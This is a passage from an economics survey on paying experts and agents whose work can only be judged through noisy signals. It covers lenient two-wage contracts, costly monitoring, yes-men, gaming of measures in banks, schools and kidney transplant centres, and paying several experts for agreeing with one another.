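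Shared errors can also make perfect agreement suspicious. Suppose the regions are independent, except that one time in ten a software fault copies one region's figure to all the others. With three readings and a bonus for a unanimous match, the rent is 1.67c. With nine readings it rises to 2.23c, because nine matching figures are more likely to come from the fault than from nine separate measurements. Paying the bonus only when exactly eight of the nine match the report would cut the rent to 1.26c, because the fault can never produce that pattern. But few firms could write such a contract with confidence, since it depends on knowing exactly how the readings go wrong.

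### Plenty of data and an agent who dislikes risk

Paying only on the most extreme evidence suits a risk-neutral agent, but for an agent who dislikes risk, the best use of plentiful data is almost the reverse. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies a producer whose employer gets n independent readings of the work, such as repeated automatic scans of a part or n students' reviews of their teacher.

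With unlimited data, the employer could pay only the first-best cost. Frick and colleagues study how fast the extra cost disappears as the number of readings, n, grows. They compare contracts by this rate because the exact best contract is usually complicated, and because a contract with a faster rate is always cheaper once there are enough readings.

With n readings, the extra cost of the best contract shrinks roughly like e^(−Dn), so each additional reading cuts it by about the same proportion. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the readings produced by shirking and those produced by working. It is the average, over the readings a shirker would produce, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reading's probability under shirking to its probability under working. If the agent could shirk in several ways, D is the smallest of their divergences, because that way of shirking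 is the hardest to detect.

A contract with only two wages achieves the same rate. The employer gives the readings a score that is higher when they look more like the result of work, and pays the high wage if the score passes a cut-off. The cut-off must be lenient, only just above the average score of someone who shirks.

The contract is lenient because an agent who works bears risk only from the chance of failing by mistake. The employer has to compensate him for that risk, so it wants such failures to be as rare as possible. A shirker who passes by luck costs the employer nothing directly, because in equilibrium nobody shirks. The chance that a shirker would pass matters only because it forces the employer to widen the gap between the two wages a little. As data accumulate, avoiding mistaken failures becomes the dominant concern.

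Linear pay does much worse. Because it rises steadily with the average reading, it varies even when the average is close to what a hard-working agent should produce. The variance of an average falls only in proportion to 1/n, and so does the extra cost. The extra cost falls at the faster rate only if pay is flat over all the results a hard-working agent is likely to produce. The lenient two-wage contract makes this flat region as wide as possible without covering a shirker's typical score.

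In Frick and colleagues' example, each reading is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the agent works or 0 if he shirks. The agent's utility from pay of w is 1 − e^(−w/10), and working lowers his utility by 0.8, so the first-best cost is 16.1. The table shows how much more than 16.1 the employer pays on average.

| Readings | Linear pay | Two wages, cut-off at 0.5 | Two wages, cut-off at 0.1 |
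|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.59 | 8.62 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.86 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.001 |

With ten readings and a cut-off at 0.5, an honest worker fails 5.7% of the time and a shirker passes just as often. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 lets the shirker pass 38% of the time but reduces the worker's failure rate to 0.2%. This more lenient contract pays 16.2 for passing and charges 3.9 for failing. The penalty is moderate, and with enough data a shirker would almost always pay it, whereas the penalties in Mirrlees's scheme are enormous and rare.

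The result holds only if there are gaps between the agent's options. If he can cut his effort by tiny amounts, no test detects the smallest cuts reliably, and the extra cost falls more slowly. If he can adjust his effort T times while the data come in, the rate at which the extra cost falls is divided by T. The result still holds when readings are correlated over time, provided the correlation averages out. Faults like those above do not average out, because they affect every reading.

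The case for a lenient cut-off also depends on the employer being able to push the agent's pay low enough to leave him no rent. Frick and colleagues consider a stricter form of limited liability, under which even an agent who fails the test is better off than if he had refused the job. Passing a shirker then matters more, because a shirker's chance of passing determines the rent. The best cut-off now treats passing a shirker and failing an agent who worked as equally important errors, and in the example with normal readings it takes four times as many readings to cut cost by the same proportion.

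### Choosing between two tests

Employers with plenty of data can also use the KL divergence to rank measurements, including many pairs that the orders discussed earlier leave unranked. Frick and colleagues compare two tests with opposite errors.

| Test | Passes if the agent works | Passes if the agent shirks | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 99% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Strict | 80% | 1% | 1.5 |

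The gentle test is better for paying a risk-averse agent on many readings, whatever his exact attitude to risk or cost of effort. A failure on it is strong evidence of shirking, so the employer can punish failures while rarely punishing an agent who worked. The two tests are equally good in the long run for someone who only wants to learn which action the agent took.

With a single reading and a risk-neutral agent who cannot be fined, the ranking reverses. The employer pays only after a pass, and an agent who works is 80 times as likely to pass the strict test as one who shirks, but only about 5 times as likely to pass the gentle test. Each unit of incentive therefore costs 1.01 with the strict test and 1.25 with the gentle one. The employer needs to know how its agents feel about risk, and whether it can fine them, before it decides which errors to reduce.

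### Buying evidence until it is strong enough

Frick and colleagues treat the data as free. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) let the employer buy as much evidence about a worker's effort as it wants, at a constant price per unit of time. The worker is risk-averse and cannot be paid less than a minimum wage. He chooses his effort once, and the employer then watches a noisy running total that tends to rise faster the harder he worked.

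The contract depends on the score, which is the amount by which the total is above or below the average for the requested effort. If the worker makes that effort, the score fluctuates with no trend. Georgiadis and Szentes show that, under certain conditions on the worker's attitude to risk, the employer should keep watching until the score reaches either an upper or a lower limit. The employer then pays the minimum wage, plus a fixed bonus if the score reached the upper limit.

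Suppose the limits are 3 and −1. Because the score has no trend, it averages zero when the employer stops, so the worker gets the bonus a quarter of the time. The average watching time is the product of the limits' distances from zero, 3 × 1 = 3. If the employer doubles both distances, the chance of a bonus stays the same and each unit of bonus provides twice the incentive, but the average watching time quadruples.

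Two wages are enough because the employer can choose when to stop watching. If it had to watch for a fixed time, the final score could take any value and the best wage would vary with it. The employer avoids paying for evidence that falls between the limits by stopping only when the score reaches one of them. The firm that stopped buying sales readings at the first contradiction used a simple version of this rule.

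In simulations, Georgiadis and Szentes find that when evidence becomes more expensive, the employer substitutes money for measurement. It buys less evidence and pays a larger bonus more often, though its total spending on monitoring still rises. The simulations hold the target effort fixed, so the bonus does not eventually fall as it did in the consultant's case. If the employer wants more effort at the same price of evidence, it raises both monitoring and the bonus.

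The conditions cover workers with constant absolute risk aversion, and those with constant relative risk aversion above one half. When relative risk aversion is constant and below one half, no best contract exists. The employer can get as close as it likes to the first-best cost by almost always paying the minimum wage and very rarely paying a huge bonus after overwhelming evidence. This scheme resembles the unanimous-match contract and has the same practical drawback.

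As with risky pay, the employer has to commit to monitoring in advance, because once the work is done it would rather not pay for the monitoring.

An employer often sees a free signal, such as a division's accounts, before deciding whether to investigate. Georgiadis and Szentes find that the employer should pay for more evidence only if the free signal falls in a middle range. If the accounts are very good or very bad, the employer should base pay on them without investigating further.

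Two readings are also enough when a third party designs the measurement. Babichenko and colleagues show that a regulator who chooses what the principal sees can achieve any feasible division of the gains that leaves neither side worse off than without the arrangement. *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2019) extends the choice of evidence to a long relationship, where the principal divides a limited monitoring capacity between looking for proof that the agent worked and proof that he did not.

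### How many grades a rating should have

Sometimes the data already exist, and the main expense is turning them into something a contract can use. A call centre, for example, records every conversation, and speech software can sort the recordings into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) models an employer who can sort such data in any way but pays more for a more informative sorting.

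The best contract sorts the data into a few grades by how strongly they suggest that the agent worked, and pays more for each higher grade. Merging two grades with equally strong evidence saves money without weakening the incentive.

One of Li and Yang's examples shows how quickly the benefit of extra grades runs out. The agent values pay of w at √w, effort costs him c, and the strength of the evidence is spread evenly over a range. Their formula for the best boundaries between grades gives these costs:

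| Number of grades | Share of honest workers in each grade, from the lowest | Pay for each grade | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67%, 33% | 0, 81c² | 27c² |
| 3 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0, 25c², 100c² | 25c² |
| 4 | 57%, 14%, 14%, 14% | 0, 12.25c², 49c², 110.25c² | 24.5c² |
| No limit | | | 24c² |

The third grade saves 2c², the fourth saves 0.5c², and all further grades together save another 0.5c². If each extra grade costs c², the employer should use three. Cheaper data processing leads to finer ratings and lower average pay. Li and Yang note that this fits surveys by Bloom and Van Reenen, who found that manufacturers with better access to information technology graded their staff more finely.

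An employer with two agents has more reason to judge them together when processing information about their performance is expensive. Rating each agent pass or fail requires the employer to distinguish four combinations of results, whereas a team bonus or a contest between the two requires distinguishing only two outcomes. If each distinction costs enough, the employer should switch to group pay even if neither agent's work affects the other's. Bloom and Van Reenen's surveys also found group evaluation more often in firms with less access to information technology.

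In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, the employer can keep collecting evidence until it is strong, so the contract needs only two wages. In Li and Yang's, the employer has a fixed set of data, so some cases will be middling. Their contract has several wages because the employer may find it worthwhile to pay for telling those cases apart.

### When a noisy test decides what gets launched

Software companies often test a new feature on a random sample of users and launch it if the measured effect is large enough. A bonus for each launch may tempt engineers to test weak ideas and hope for a lucky result. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pay an engineer who knows more than the company about how good an idea might be. The company can combine a launch bonus with a share of the feature's long-run value, but it can charge the engineer only a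 limited amount if the feature does harm.

The company does not know how good the engineer's ideas are likely to be, so Liu and colleagues look for the contract that guarantees the company the largest fraction of the surplus, however good or bad the idea is.

Suppose a test costs the engineer 20 and the company 80. An idea has a 50% chance of having no effect, and otherwise has a value that only the engineer knows. The measured effect has a standard deviation of 100. The company launches the feature if the measured effect exceeds 196, so a useless feature passes 2.5% of the time.

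The test is worth its total cost of 100 if the idea's possible value is at least 265. Such an idea gets launched 39% of the time, and testing it costs the engineer 20, so a launch bonus of about 51 (20/0.39) makes the engineer just willing to test it. Testing a feature the engineer knows to be useless would earn an average bonus of only 1.3. It would be profitable for the engineer only if the launch bonus exceeded 800.

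The alternative is to give the engineer 20% of the feature's value, matching the engineer's share of the costs. This gets the same ideas tested, but it pays more for the best ones. If the possible value is 500, the surplus is about 150. The company keeps 143 of it with the launch bonus and 120 with the value share. In the worst case, the bonus leaves the company about 90% of the surplus, compared with 80% with the value share. Liu and colleagues prove that a pure launch bonus is always best when an unsuccessful idea has no effect.

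More noise raises the bonus and reduces innovation. If the standard deviation doubles to 200 and the company doubles its cut-off to keep false positives at 2.5%, an idea is worth testing only if its possible value is at least 395. The company then launches an idea at this margin 27% of the time, and the bonus rises to 75.

Sharing value becomes necessary in some cases where the idea is expected to be good enough to justify the test but might turn out to do harm. A launch bonus alone gives the engineer no reason to worry about harm. A value share does, but the limit on what the engineer can be charged protects them from part of the loss. If the limit is very low, no mix of bonus and share guarantees the company any positive fraction of the surplus. With a somewhat higher limit, a contract must use both to guarantee a positive fraction, and with a high enough limit the company can use value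 sharing alone. With a perfectly accurate test this problem would disappear, since harmful features would never be launched.

But the stakes in these cases can be very small. In Liu and colleagues' numerical example, a test costs 0.75 in total, and an unwise test loses at most about 0.0001 on average. The loss is so small because harmful features rarely pass a cut-off that only 2.5% of useless ones pass, and very harmful ones almost never do. A contract can therefore fail to guarantee the company any fraction of the surplus because of ideas on which there is almost nothing to gain or lose. To address this, Liu and colleagues also look for the contract with the best guarantee on ideas whose surplus exceeds some minimum. If any contract can give a positive guarantee on those ideas, the best one always includes a launch bonus, and with a high enough minimum it is a launch bonus alone.

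That result assumes the company knows the odds and the value of the good outcome it expects. If it knows only a lower limit on the chance that a feature is harmless, no mix of the two payments guarantees it a positive fraction of the surplus on every idea. For ideas with a large enough surplus, the best contract uses both payments. A launch bonus alone would discourage an engineer from testing an idea that rarely succeeds, and so rarely leads to a launch, even if success would be extremely valuable.

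## What if the expert can predict or influence the measurement?

Every contract so far has relied on conditional independence, which means the consultant can improve her chance of a bonus only by learning about profitability. But sales also depend on advertising, the weather and how much stock retailers have ordered. A consultant who can find out about these may earn more by studying them than by doing the research.

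### Predicting the signal

Take the all-or-nothing research again, which costs c and makes the consultant right 90% of the time. Suppose she can instead find out exactly what the sales data will show, at a cost of d, perhaps through a friend in the sales department. She then reports whatever the data will show and is certain of the bonus, 2c/(AQ). Honest research leaves her with a rent of c/(AQ), which is half the bonus. She therefore prefers honest research only if

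c/(AQ) ≥ 2c/(AQ) − d, or d ≥ c/(AQ).

| Signal's accuracy | Bonus | Rent from honest research | Lowest d that keeps her honest | Accuracy of her report if she predicts sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.125c | 1.56c | 1.56c | 90% |
| 70% | 6.25c | 3.125c | 3.125c | 70% |
| 60% | 12.5c | 6.25c | 6.25c | 60% |
| 55% | 25c | 12.5c | 12.5c | 55% |

Noise adds the same amount to the expert's rent and to the temptation to predict the measurement. It also makes such predictions more harmful, because they are worse advice when the data are noisier. In the factory example, the firm pays 4,125 on average for honest advice worth 5,000. If the consultant predicts sales instead, the firm pays 6,250 for advice worth 2,500.

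A larger bonus makes predicting sales more attractive relative to doing the research. An extra 100 is worth 100 to a consultant who knows what the data will show, but only 66 on average to one who does the research, since she agrees with the data 66% of the time. If the bonus rises from 6,250 to 10,000, the minimum cost of prediction needed to deter her from it rises from 3,125 to 4,400. The bonus must be at least 2c/(AQ) to make research worthwhile and at most 2(d − c)/(1 − AQ) to make prediction unattractive. If d is 4,000, any bonus between 6,250 and about 8,820 meets both conditions, but if d is 3,000, no bonus does. A firm that is unsure of the consultant's costs and raises the bonus to be safe may therefore lead her to predict sales instead of doing the research.

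Fines do not help either, because they leave the gap between the payments at 6.25c, and a consultant who predicts sales still gains that gap. Noise can therefore prevent honest research even when the consultant is risk-neutral and can pay any fine. The firm also cannot do better by changing the four payments separately. The gaps after strong and weak sales must average at least 6.25c to make research worthwhile, and a consultant who predicts sales collects them in the 34% of cases where an honest one would not.

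### Studying the wrong thing

Few consultants could learn the sales figures exactly, but even an imperfect prediction can be tempting. If the sales data are 70% accurate, a study that costs the same as the research is more profitable for the consultant when it predicts the sales reading correctly more than 66% of the time. If the data are 55% accurate, the study only has to predict the reading correctly more than 54% of the time, even if it reveals nothing about long-run profits.

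For example, suppose, as in the last section, that regional sales measure the product's popularity at launch. A consultant who studies popularity and gets it exactly right matches one region's figure 75% of the time. She prefers studying popularity to honest research if it costs less than 1.56c, so she might spend more on the wrong study than honest research would have cost. Paying her only when all three regions match her report doesn't change this limit, because all three figures depend on the same popularity.

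If the shortcut matches the data less often than honest research does, a larger bonus helps. Suppose the consultant knows, without doing any research, that products launched before Christmas tend to sell well, and can match the data 58% of the time from the launch date alone. Research now improves her chances by only 8 percentage points instead of 16, so the bonus has to double to 12.5c. The firm could instead write the launch date into the contract and pay more for correct predictions that go against the seasonal pattern.

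*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) uses a similar idea for students who grade each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes work, but spotting typos is easy, and students who all grade by typos will agree with each other. The paper proposes comparing quality grades separately for essays with and without typos, and paying for variety in the grades as well as agreement. Giving every essay without typos a high grade then earns nothing, but the method only blocks shortcuts the designer has thought of.

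### Yes-men

An employee whose pay depends on the boss's opinion can try to predict that opinion instead of working on the problem. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisors' views, and that firms may do best to drop incentive pay to keep workers honest. *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number and asks an employee for a better one. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

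Suppose the number is annual demand, with a prior estimate of 100. The prior, the employee's finding and the boss's estimate all have errors with a standard deviation of 20, and the employee's pay falls with the squared gap between his report and the boss's estimate. If he finds 140 and knows nothing about the boss's view, he reports 120, which is also his best estimate of demand. If he also hears a rumour that the boss's estimate is 100, and the rumour's error has a standard deviation of 20 too, his best estimate of demand falls to 116. But his best guess at the boss's estimate is 108, so he reports 108, which gives his own finding half the weight it has in his best estimate of demand.

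The boss in this model should not reveal an opinion until the employee has reported, and should keep employees from conferring if they are paid for agreeing with each other. *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions known, and suggests that this is because the bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a firm must choose between effort and honesty. They show that under a better-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both works and reports truthfully, and the firm achieves the first best. In the demand example, the boss might preserve honest reporting by asking for the finding and the rumour separately, working out the implied guess of 108, and paying according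 to that guess. The employee would then lose nothing by reporting both honestly, and the boss could give the finding of 140 its proper weight. But this would not make up for the work lost if the employee had spent his time collecting rumours instead of studying demand.

### Changing the reading

An expert may also be able to influence the measurement. If the consultant can guarantee strong sales in advance, say by getting a large retailer to place an early order, this is as good for her as predicting them, and the same threshold applies. The problem is worse if she can wait to see how sales are going and then reverse the reading at a cost of m. If m is less than the bonus, she will do so whenever the data contradict her report, which happens 34% of the time after research and 50% of the time after a guess. Research therefore saves her 0.16m on average, which covers its cost, c, only if m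 is at least 6.25c, however large the bonus. With 55% accurate data, m must be at least 25c.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström describes a similar case at the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As it tightened the targets, some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far more from the damage to its reputation. In Atlanta, test results affected how officials judged schools. Investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. These cases show that manipulation can be extensive, but not how common it is or how much of it the incentives caused.

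### Measures that miss part of the job

A measure can also go wrong without anyone cheating. Much of a salesperson's value may lie in what they do for the firm's reputation, which sales figures miss. George Baker's papers of 1992 and 2002 study measures that don't match what the principal values. Holmström illustrates the problem with a linear model in which an agent divides effort between two tasks, e₁ and e₂. Each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal, so the true values are (1, 1). The measure is x = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂, and the agent gets a fixed sum plus αx. Effort costs the agent (e₁² + e₂²)/2, and neither noise nor risk aversion matters for now.

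The agent puts effort αg₁ into the first task and αg₂ into the second. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus its cost, is

α(g₁ + g₂) − α²(g₁² + g₂²)/2.

The best rate is α = (g₁ + g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²), which gives a surplus of

(g₁ + g₂)² / [2(g₁² + g₂²)].

A measure with weights (1, 1) gives the maximum surplus of 1, with one unit of effort on each task. With weights (1, 0), the agent does none of the second task and the surplus is 0.5. With weights (1, 0.5), the best rate is 1.2, and the agent does 1.2 units of the first task and 0.6 of the second, for a surplus of 0.9. That is too much of the first task and too little of the second, but even a partial record of the second task recovers 0.4 of the 0.5 lost when it isn't measured at all.

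Only the direction of the weights matters, because the principal can offset a doubling of both weights by halving α. A measure achieves a share of the maximum surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between its weights and the true values, so a measure at 45 degrees to them loses half the surplus.

More precise readings do not reduce this loss. If the measurement also has noise with variance σ² and the agent has risk aversion r, as in the linear model with one task, then g₁² + g₂² in the surplus formula becomes g₁² + g₂² + rσ², and more precision lowers only the rσ² term.

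| Weights in the measure | Surplus with exact readings | Surplus if rσ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Removing all the noise from the narrow measure raises the surplus only from 0.25 to 0.5. The complete measure yields more than 0.5 with noise of 1, and stays above it until rσ² reaches 2. A firm that chooses measures for their precision may therefore choose the wrong one. Likewise, even with unlimited sales data, a firm cannot reward an expert for researching why a product will fail if every cause of failure leads to the same sales.

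The measure can also include work that the principal doesn't value. In Holmström's example, the measure counts two tasks equally, but only the first has value, and the second represents manipulation. At a pay rate of 1, the agent does one unit of each. The useful work is worth 1 and the two efforts together cost 1, so the surplus is zero. Halving the rate halves both efforts and raises the surplus to 0.25, half of what a measure of the useful work alone would achieve.

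### Tasks that compete for time

In those examples, working on one task didn't make the other harder. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper is about tasks that compete for the same time, where one is easy to measure and the other is not. Suppose a worker is happy to put in one unit of time for a fixed wage, and working more or less than this costs him half the square of the difference. He doesn't mind how he divides his time between quantity and quality. The firm needs both, and the value of the work is twice the time he spends on whichever gets less.

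On a fixed wage, the worker does half a unit each of quantity and quality work, which is worth 1. If the firm adds any bonus for quantity alone, he moves all his time to quantity and the value drops to zero. A bonus can help only if quality earns the same rate, but noise in the quality measure then makes his pay risky. With rσ² = 4 for that measure, the best rate on both tasks is 0.2 and the surplus is 1.1. If the firm cannot measure quality at all, the best rate is zero, even though it can measure quantity perfectly.

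Holmström shows that the effect runs in the same direction when substitution is only partial. Whenever spending more time on one task makes the other harder, the firm should pay less for the well-measured task than it would if that were the only task. The firm can therefore also encourage quality by cutting the reward for quantity.

### Hospitals judged by survival

Some of the best field evidence on gaming comes from the regulation of American kidney transplants, although it involves hospitals threatened with punishment rather than experts offered a bonus for their reports. From 2007, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance for these operations, judged transplant centres by how many of their transplant patients died within a year, compared with the number a statistical model predicted. Centres risked losing their certification if they had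 more than 1.5 times as many deaths as predicted and chance was an unlikely explanation for the excess. The measure left out an important part of the job, because it did not count patients who died on the waiting list without a transplant.

A centre can therefore raise its survival rate by treating fewer people. If half of 100 patients have a 98% chance of surviving the year and half have a 90% chance, average survival is 94%. If the centre turns away 20 of the riskier patients, survival rises to 95%, although nobody gets better care. The risk adjustment in the CMS model should remove this gain, but only if it captures all the risks that surgeons can see.

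*Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers* (Ng, 2024) examines kidney offers from 2003 to 2012. CMS published its model, so a centre could track its own score between official reports. It could also decline a kidney without telling the patient. Ng reconstructs each centre's score on the day of each offer and compares acceptance before and after the reform. The control group consists of centres with fewer than half the predicted deaths, which were unlikely to cross the threshold. Only 2% of the centres that started a six-month period in this group ended it above the threshold.

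Acceptance rates fell as centres approached the threshold, where they were 6.1 percentage points (22%) lower than they would otherwise have been. Centres with scores well below the threshold mainly avoided riskier combinations of patient and kidney, while those close to it turned down combinations of all kinds. The two groups had followed similar trends before the reform. The comparison depends on surgeons calculating their scores roughly as Ng assumes, an assumption based on conversations with surgeons.

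Noise made the problem worse. Centres that did fewer transplants cut back more, and their scores depend more on luck. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, a centre with 2 predicted deaths has about a 14% chance of exceeding 1.5 times that number by luck alone, compared with about 1% for a centre with 20 predicted deaths. The official test for chance protected small centres from some of these false alarms, but Ng reports that surgeons did not follow it closely because it required data from other centres.

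Ng finds little change in deaths within a year of a patient's first kidney offer. The share of kidneys that went unused also stayed fairly stable, so Ng concludes that the declined kidneys mostly went to patients further down the list. Stith and Hirth (2016), in *The Effect of Performance Standards on Health Care Provider Behavior*, reach a harsher conclusion from data on 266 kidney centres between 2001 and 2012. Publishing the results alone had no effect. Once CMS enforced the standard, centres did fewer transplants and selected healthier patients rather than improving quality. The two studies differ on how much the rule reduced supply, but both find that centres became more selective, and neither finds that survival improved.

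CMS ended this use of survival rates in 2019. Akin and Heumann (2026) ask in *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming* what the best such rule would have looked like. In their theoretical model, a regulator sees only average survival, which centres can raise by investing in care or by removing patients from the list. Some centres have built-in advantages, such as easier access to surgeons. The regulator can act only by "flagging" a centre, which burdens both of them.

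The best rule in the model never flags centres above a certain quality. A stricter standard for the best centres would mean flagging all the weaker ones more often, which would do more harm than the improvement at the top would do good. The best centres therefore invest too little, while the weakest face a standard that is too high for them and remove too many patients. Better design reduces the gaming but does not eliminate it if the regulator can see only survival.

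### Weaker incentives

The simplest response is to tie less of the expert's pay to the measure. Holmström sees this as one reason why most employees receive fixed pay, and why firms rely on rules, set hours and promotion instead. He cites Anderson and Schmittlein's studies of salespeople in the electronics industry, which found that firms tended to use employees on fixed wages when performance was hard to evaluate or work other than selling was important. These employees could not sell other firms' products. The alternative was to use independent representatives, who were paid by commission and could sell for anyone.

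Weaker incentives lead to less thorough research. In the last section's example, accuracy of A = 2p − 1 cost the consultant kA²/2. To get a 90% accurate study with 70% accurate sales data, the firm must offer a bonus of 4k, but the consultant will then predict sales instead if that costs less than 1.68k. If predicting sales costs k, the firm has to lower the bonus to about 2.2k to prevent this, and the study is then right 72% of the time, barely more often than the sales data. If the research is all or nothing, the consultant does none for a bonus below 2c/(AQ).

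### Keeping the measure uncertain

The firm can also make the signal harder to predict. Suppose it has two measures, each 70% accurate and with unrelated errors, and tosses a coin after the report to decide which one to pay on. An honest consultant still wins 66% of the time, so the bonus and the average payment stay the same. A consultant who learns one measure in advance wins only 79% of the time, because the two measures agree 58% of the time. Learning both doesn't improve her chances, since she can't match both when they disagree. The lowest d that keeps her honest falls from 3.125c to 1.81c.

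The expert has to trust the firm to toss the coin, because otherwise the firm could pick the measure that contradicts her. Secrecy also tends to wear off when the same contract is used repeatedly, and makes it harder for people to know what they should be doing. Holmström notes that employees often complain about this.

Regulators can randomize inspections instead. According to Akin and Heumann, the American transplant network considered a scheme that would never review the best centres and always review the worst, with a 10% or 50% chance of review for the two groups in between. A centre then gains less from moving its score just past a threshold. However, the scheme would occasionally review a centre that has done nothing wrong.

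### Adding measures

Using several readings can reduce both the rent and the appeal of prediction. When the firm pays only if three independent readings all match the report, the rent is 1.46c. A consultant who learns one reading in advance and reports it still needs the other two to match, so she stays honest if d is at least 1.46c, compared with 3.125c for a single reading. As the popularity example showed, this fails if she can study something that all the readings share.

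When an expert has several tasks, each added measure should cover something the others miss. CMS took this approach in a scheme for kidney transplant hospitals that began in July 2025. *Redesigning transplant and OPO center incentives* (2026) quotes Chan and Roth's account of the scheme, in which hospitals can earn 60 points for the number of transplants, 20 for accepting kidney offers and 20 for how long the transplanted kidneys keep working. A hospital that turns away risky patients may still protect its points for how long kidneys last, but it now risks losing points for transplants and accepted offers.

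Under CMS's June 2026 rule, *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), each point of a hospital's total score above 60 adds $375 for every transplant covered by Medicare. A hospital that scores 80 and does 100 such transplants receives $750,000.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. The kidney specialists' society ASN (2026) pointed out that some hospitals would do more transplants by accepting more complex patients and organs, and would then lose quality points unless CMS adjusted for risk. The June 2026 rule adds this adjustment. It also requires hospitals to tell Medicare patients within ten days if a change of status stops them from receiving organ offers, and to explain why. Patients therefore learn of a decision that the regulator in Akin and Heumann's model can't see.

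### Separating the tasks

If a well-measured task crowds out a poorly measured one, the firm can give them to different people. Holmström and Milgrom show that one worker should do the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest, with weak ones. The two should not share a task, because a second person on a noisy task also needs a risk premium. In the example with a bonus rate of 0.2 and noise of 4, the premium is 0.08 for one worker and 0.16 in total for two. A school applying this would pay some teachers for test results and leave social skills to others who are not judged on tests.

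But some tasks are hard to separate. A transplant centre both chooses its patients and operates on them, and both affect survival. People with separate jobs can also work against each other. In the United States, separate organizations recover organs from donors and pass them to transplant centres. Chan and Roth report that after CMS began grading the recovery organizations in 2021, the low performers recovered more organs, but discards also rose sharply, and the organizations relied more on risky organs and more often bypassed the official order of patients. Chan and Roth propose rewarding recovery organizations and transplant centres jointly for patients' health. Akin and Heumann describe a laboratory experiment by Chan and Roth in which regulating the two jointly increased the number of transplants.

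## What can be used besides the noisy signal?

If the sales data are poor, or the consultant can predict them, the firm can look for another way to check her work. It could hire a second consultant and compare the two reports. It could promise to reward advice that it will recognise as good, even though it could never prove this in court. It could also wait for the truth before paying, or make decisions that reveal the truth.

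### A second expert as the measurement

*Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) studies a principal who can base pay only on the reports of several experts. There are two states, and the experts' errors are independent given the state. The experts are risk-neutral, cannot be fined, and each choose how accurate to be. The US National Science Foundation tried something similar in 2013, when applicants for one programme ranked each other's proposals and gained or lost standing depending on how closely their rankings matched the overall ranking. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a customer can give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match.

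Each expert can be paid for matching the other experts' reports instead of the sales data, and the earlier formulas still apply. Suppose two consultants do the all-or-nothing research, which costs c and makes each right 90% of the time, and they earn a bonus only when they agree. Each consultant's report is then a signal with Q = 0.8 for paying the other. The bonus is 3.125c, and each consultant costs the firm 2.56c on average, or 5.13c for both. One consultant paid on 70% accurate sales data costs 4.13c, so a second isn't worth hiring just as a check. If the data is less than about 65% accurate, two consultants paid for agreeing cost less than one paid on the data.

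Azrieli proves that no contract is cheaper than one that pays an expert only when all the reports match. The firm can treat the sales data as one more report. If it uses the careless clerk's figures, which are 60% accurate, and pays each consultant a bonus only for agreeing with both the other consultant and the data, the total cost falls to 4.9c. The factory advice was worth 5c, so the firm can afford research that would cost 7.25c from one consultant paid on those figures.

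The second report does not improve the factory decision itself. If the consultants agree, the firm follows them, and if they disagree, it can do no better than toss a coin, so it is still right 90% of the time. The second report would be useful if the firm had more than two options, because agreement makes the firm much surer of the answer.

The cost changes in an unexpected way when accuracy is adjustable. Suppose again that an accuracy of A = 2p − 1 costs an expert kA²/2, and that the first expert must be right 90% of the time.

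| Second expert's accuracy | Average pay, first expert | Average pay, second expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8.64k | 0.14k | 8.78k |
| 60% | 4.64k | 0.29k | 4.93k |
| 70% | 2.64k | 0.66k | 3.30k |
| 79% | 2.02k | 1.06k | 3.08k |
| 90% | 1.64k | 1.64k | 3.28k |

Better work from the second expert costs more, but it reduces what the firm must pay the first expert. Up to about 79% accuracy, the saving exceeds the extra cost. The firm should therefore never ask for less than that, whatever the advice is for, because it would pay more in total for less accurate work.

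For the factory decision, having experts who are right 90% and 79% of the time is also better than having two equally careful ones, since it saves 0.2k and the firm only needs the better report. Azrieli finds that uneven effort is often best even when the experts are identical. Two experts who are right 87.5% and 62.5% of the time are more informative, in Blackwell's sense, than two who are each right 75% of the time, although the average accuracy is the same. Two experts at 75% are in turn more informative than three who are each right two thirds of the time. Equally able experts may therefore be paid unequally for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

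Large panels of careless experts are a bad idea for a similar reason. If even the first bit of effort has a cost, each extra expert adds at least a minimum amount to the total payment. In one of Azrieli's examples, no decision problem justifies hiring more than six experts.

### Peer prediction, and how it fails

Paying for agreement works well when success and failure are equally likely, but it can fail when they aren't. If one product in five succeeds and each of two consultants is right 70% of the time, a consultant who finds "profitable" puts the chance of success at 37% and the chance that her colleague also finds "profitable" at 45%. If the bonus is the same for any agreement, she is more likely to earn it by reporting "unprofitable".

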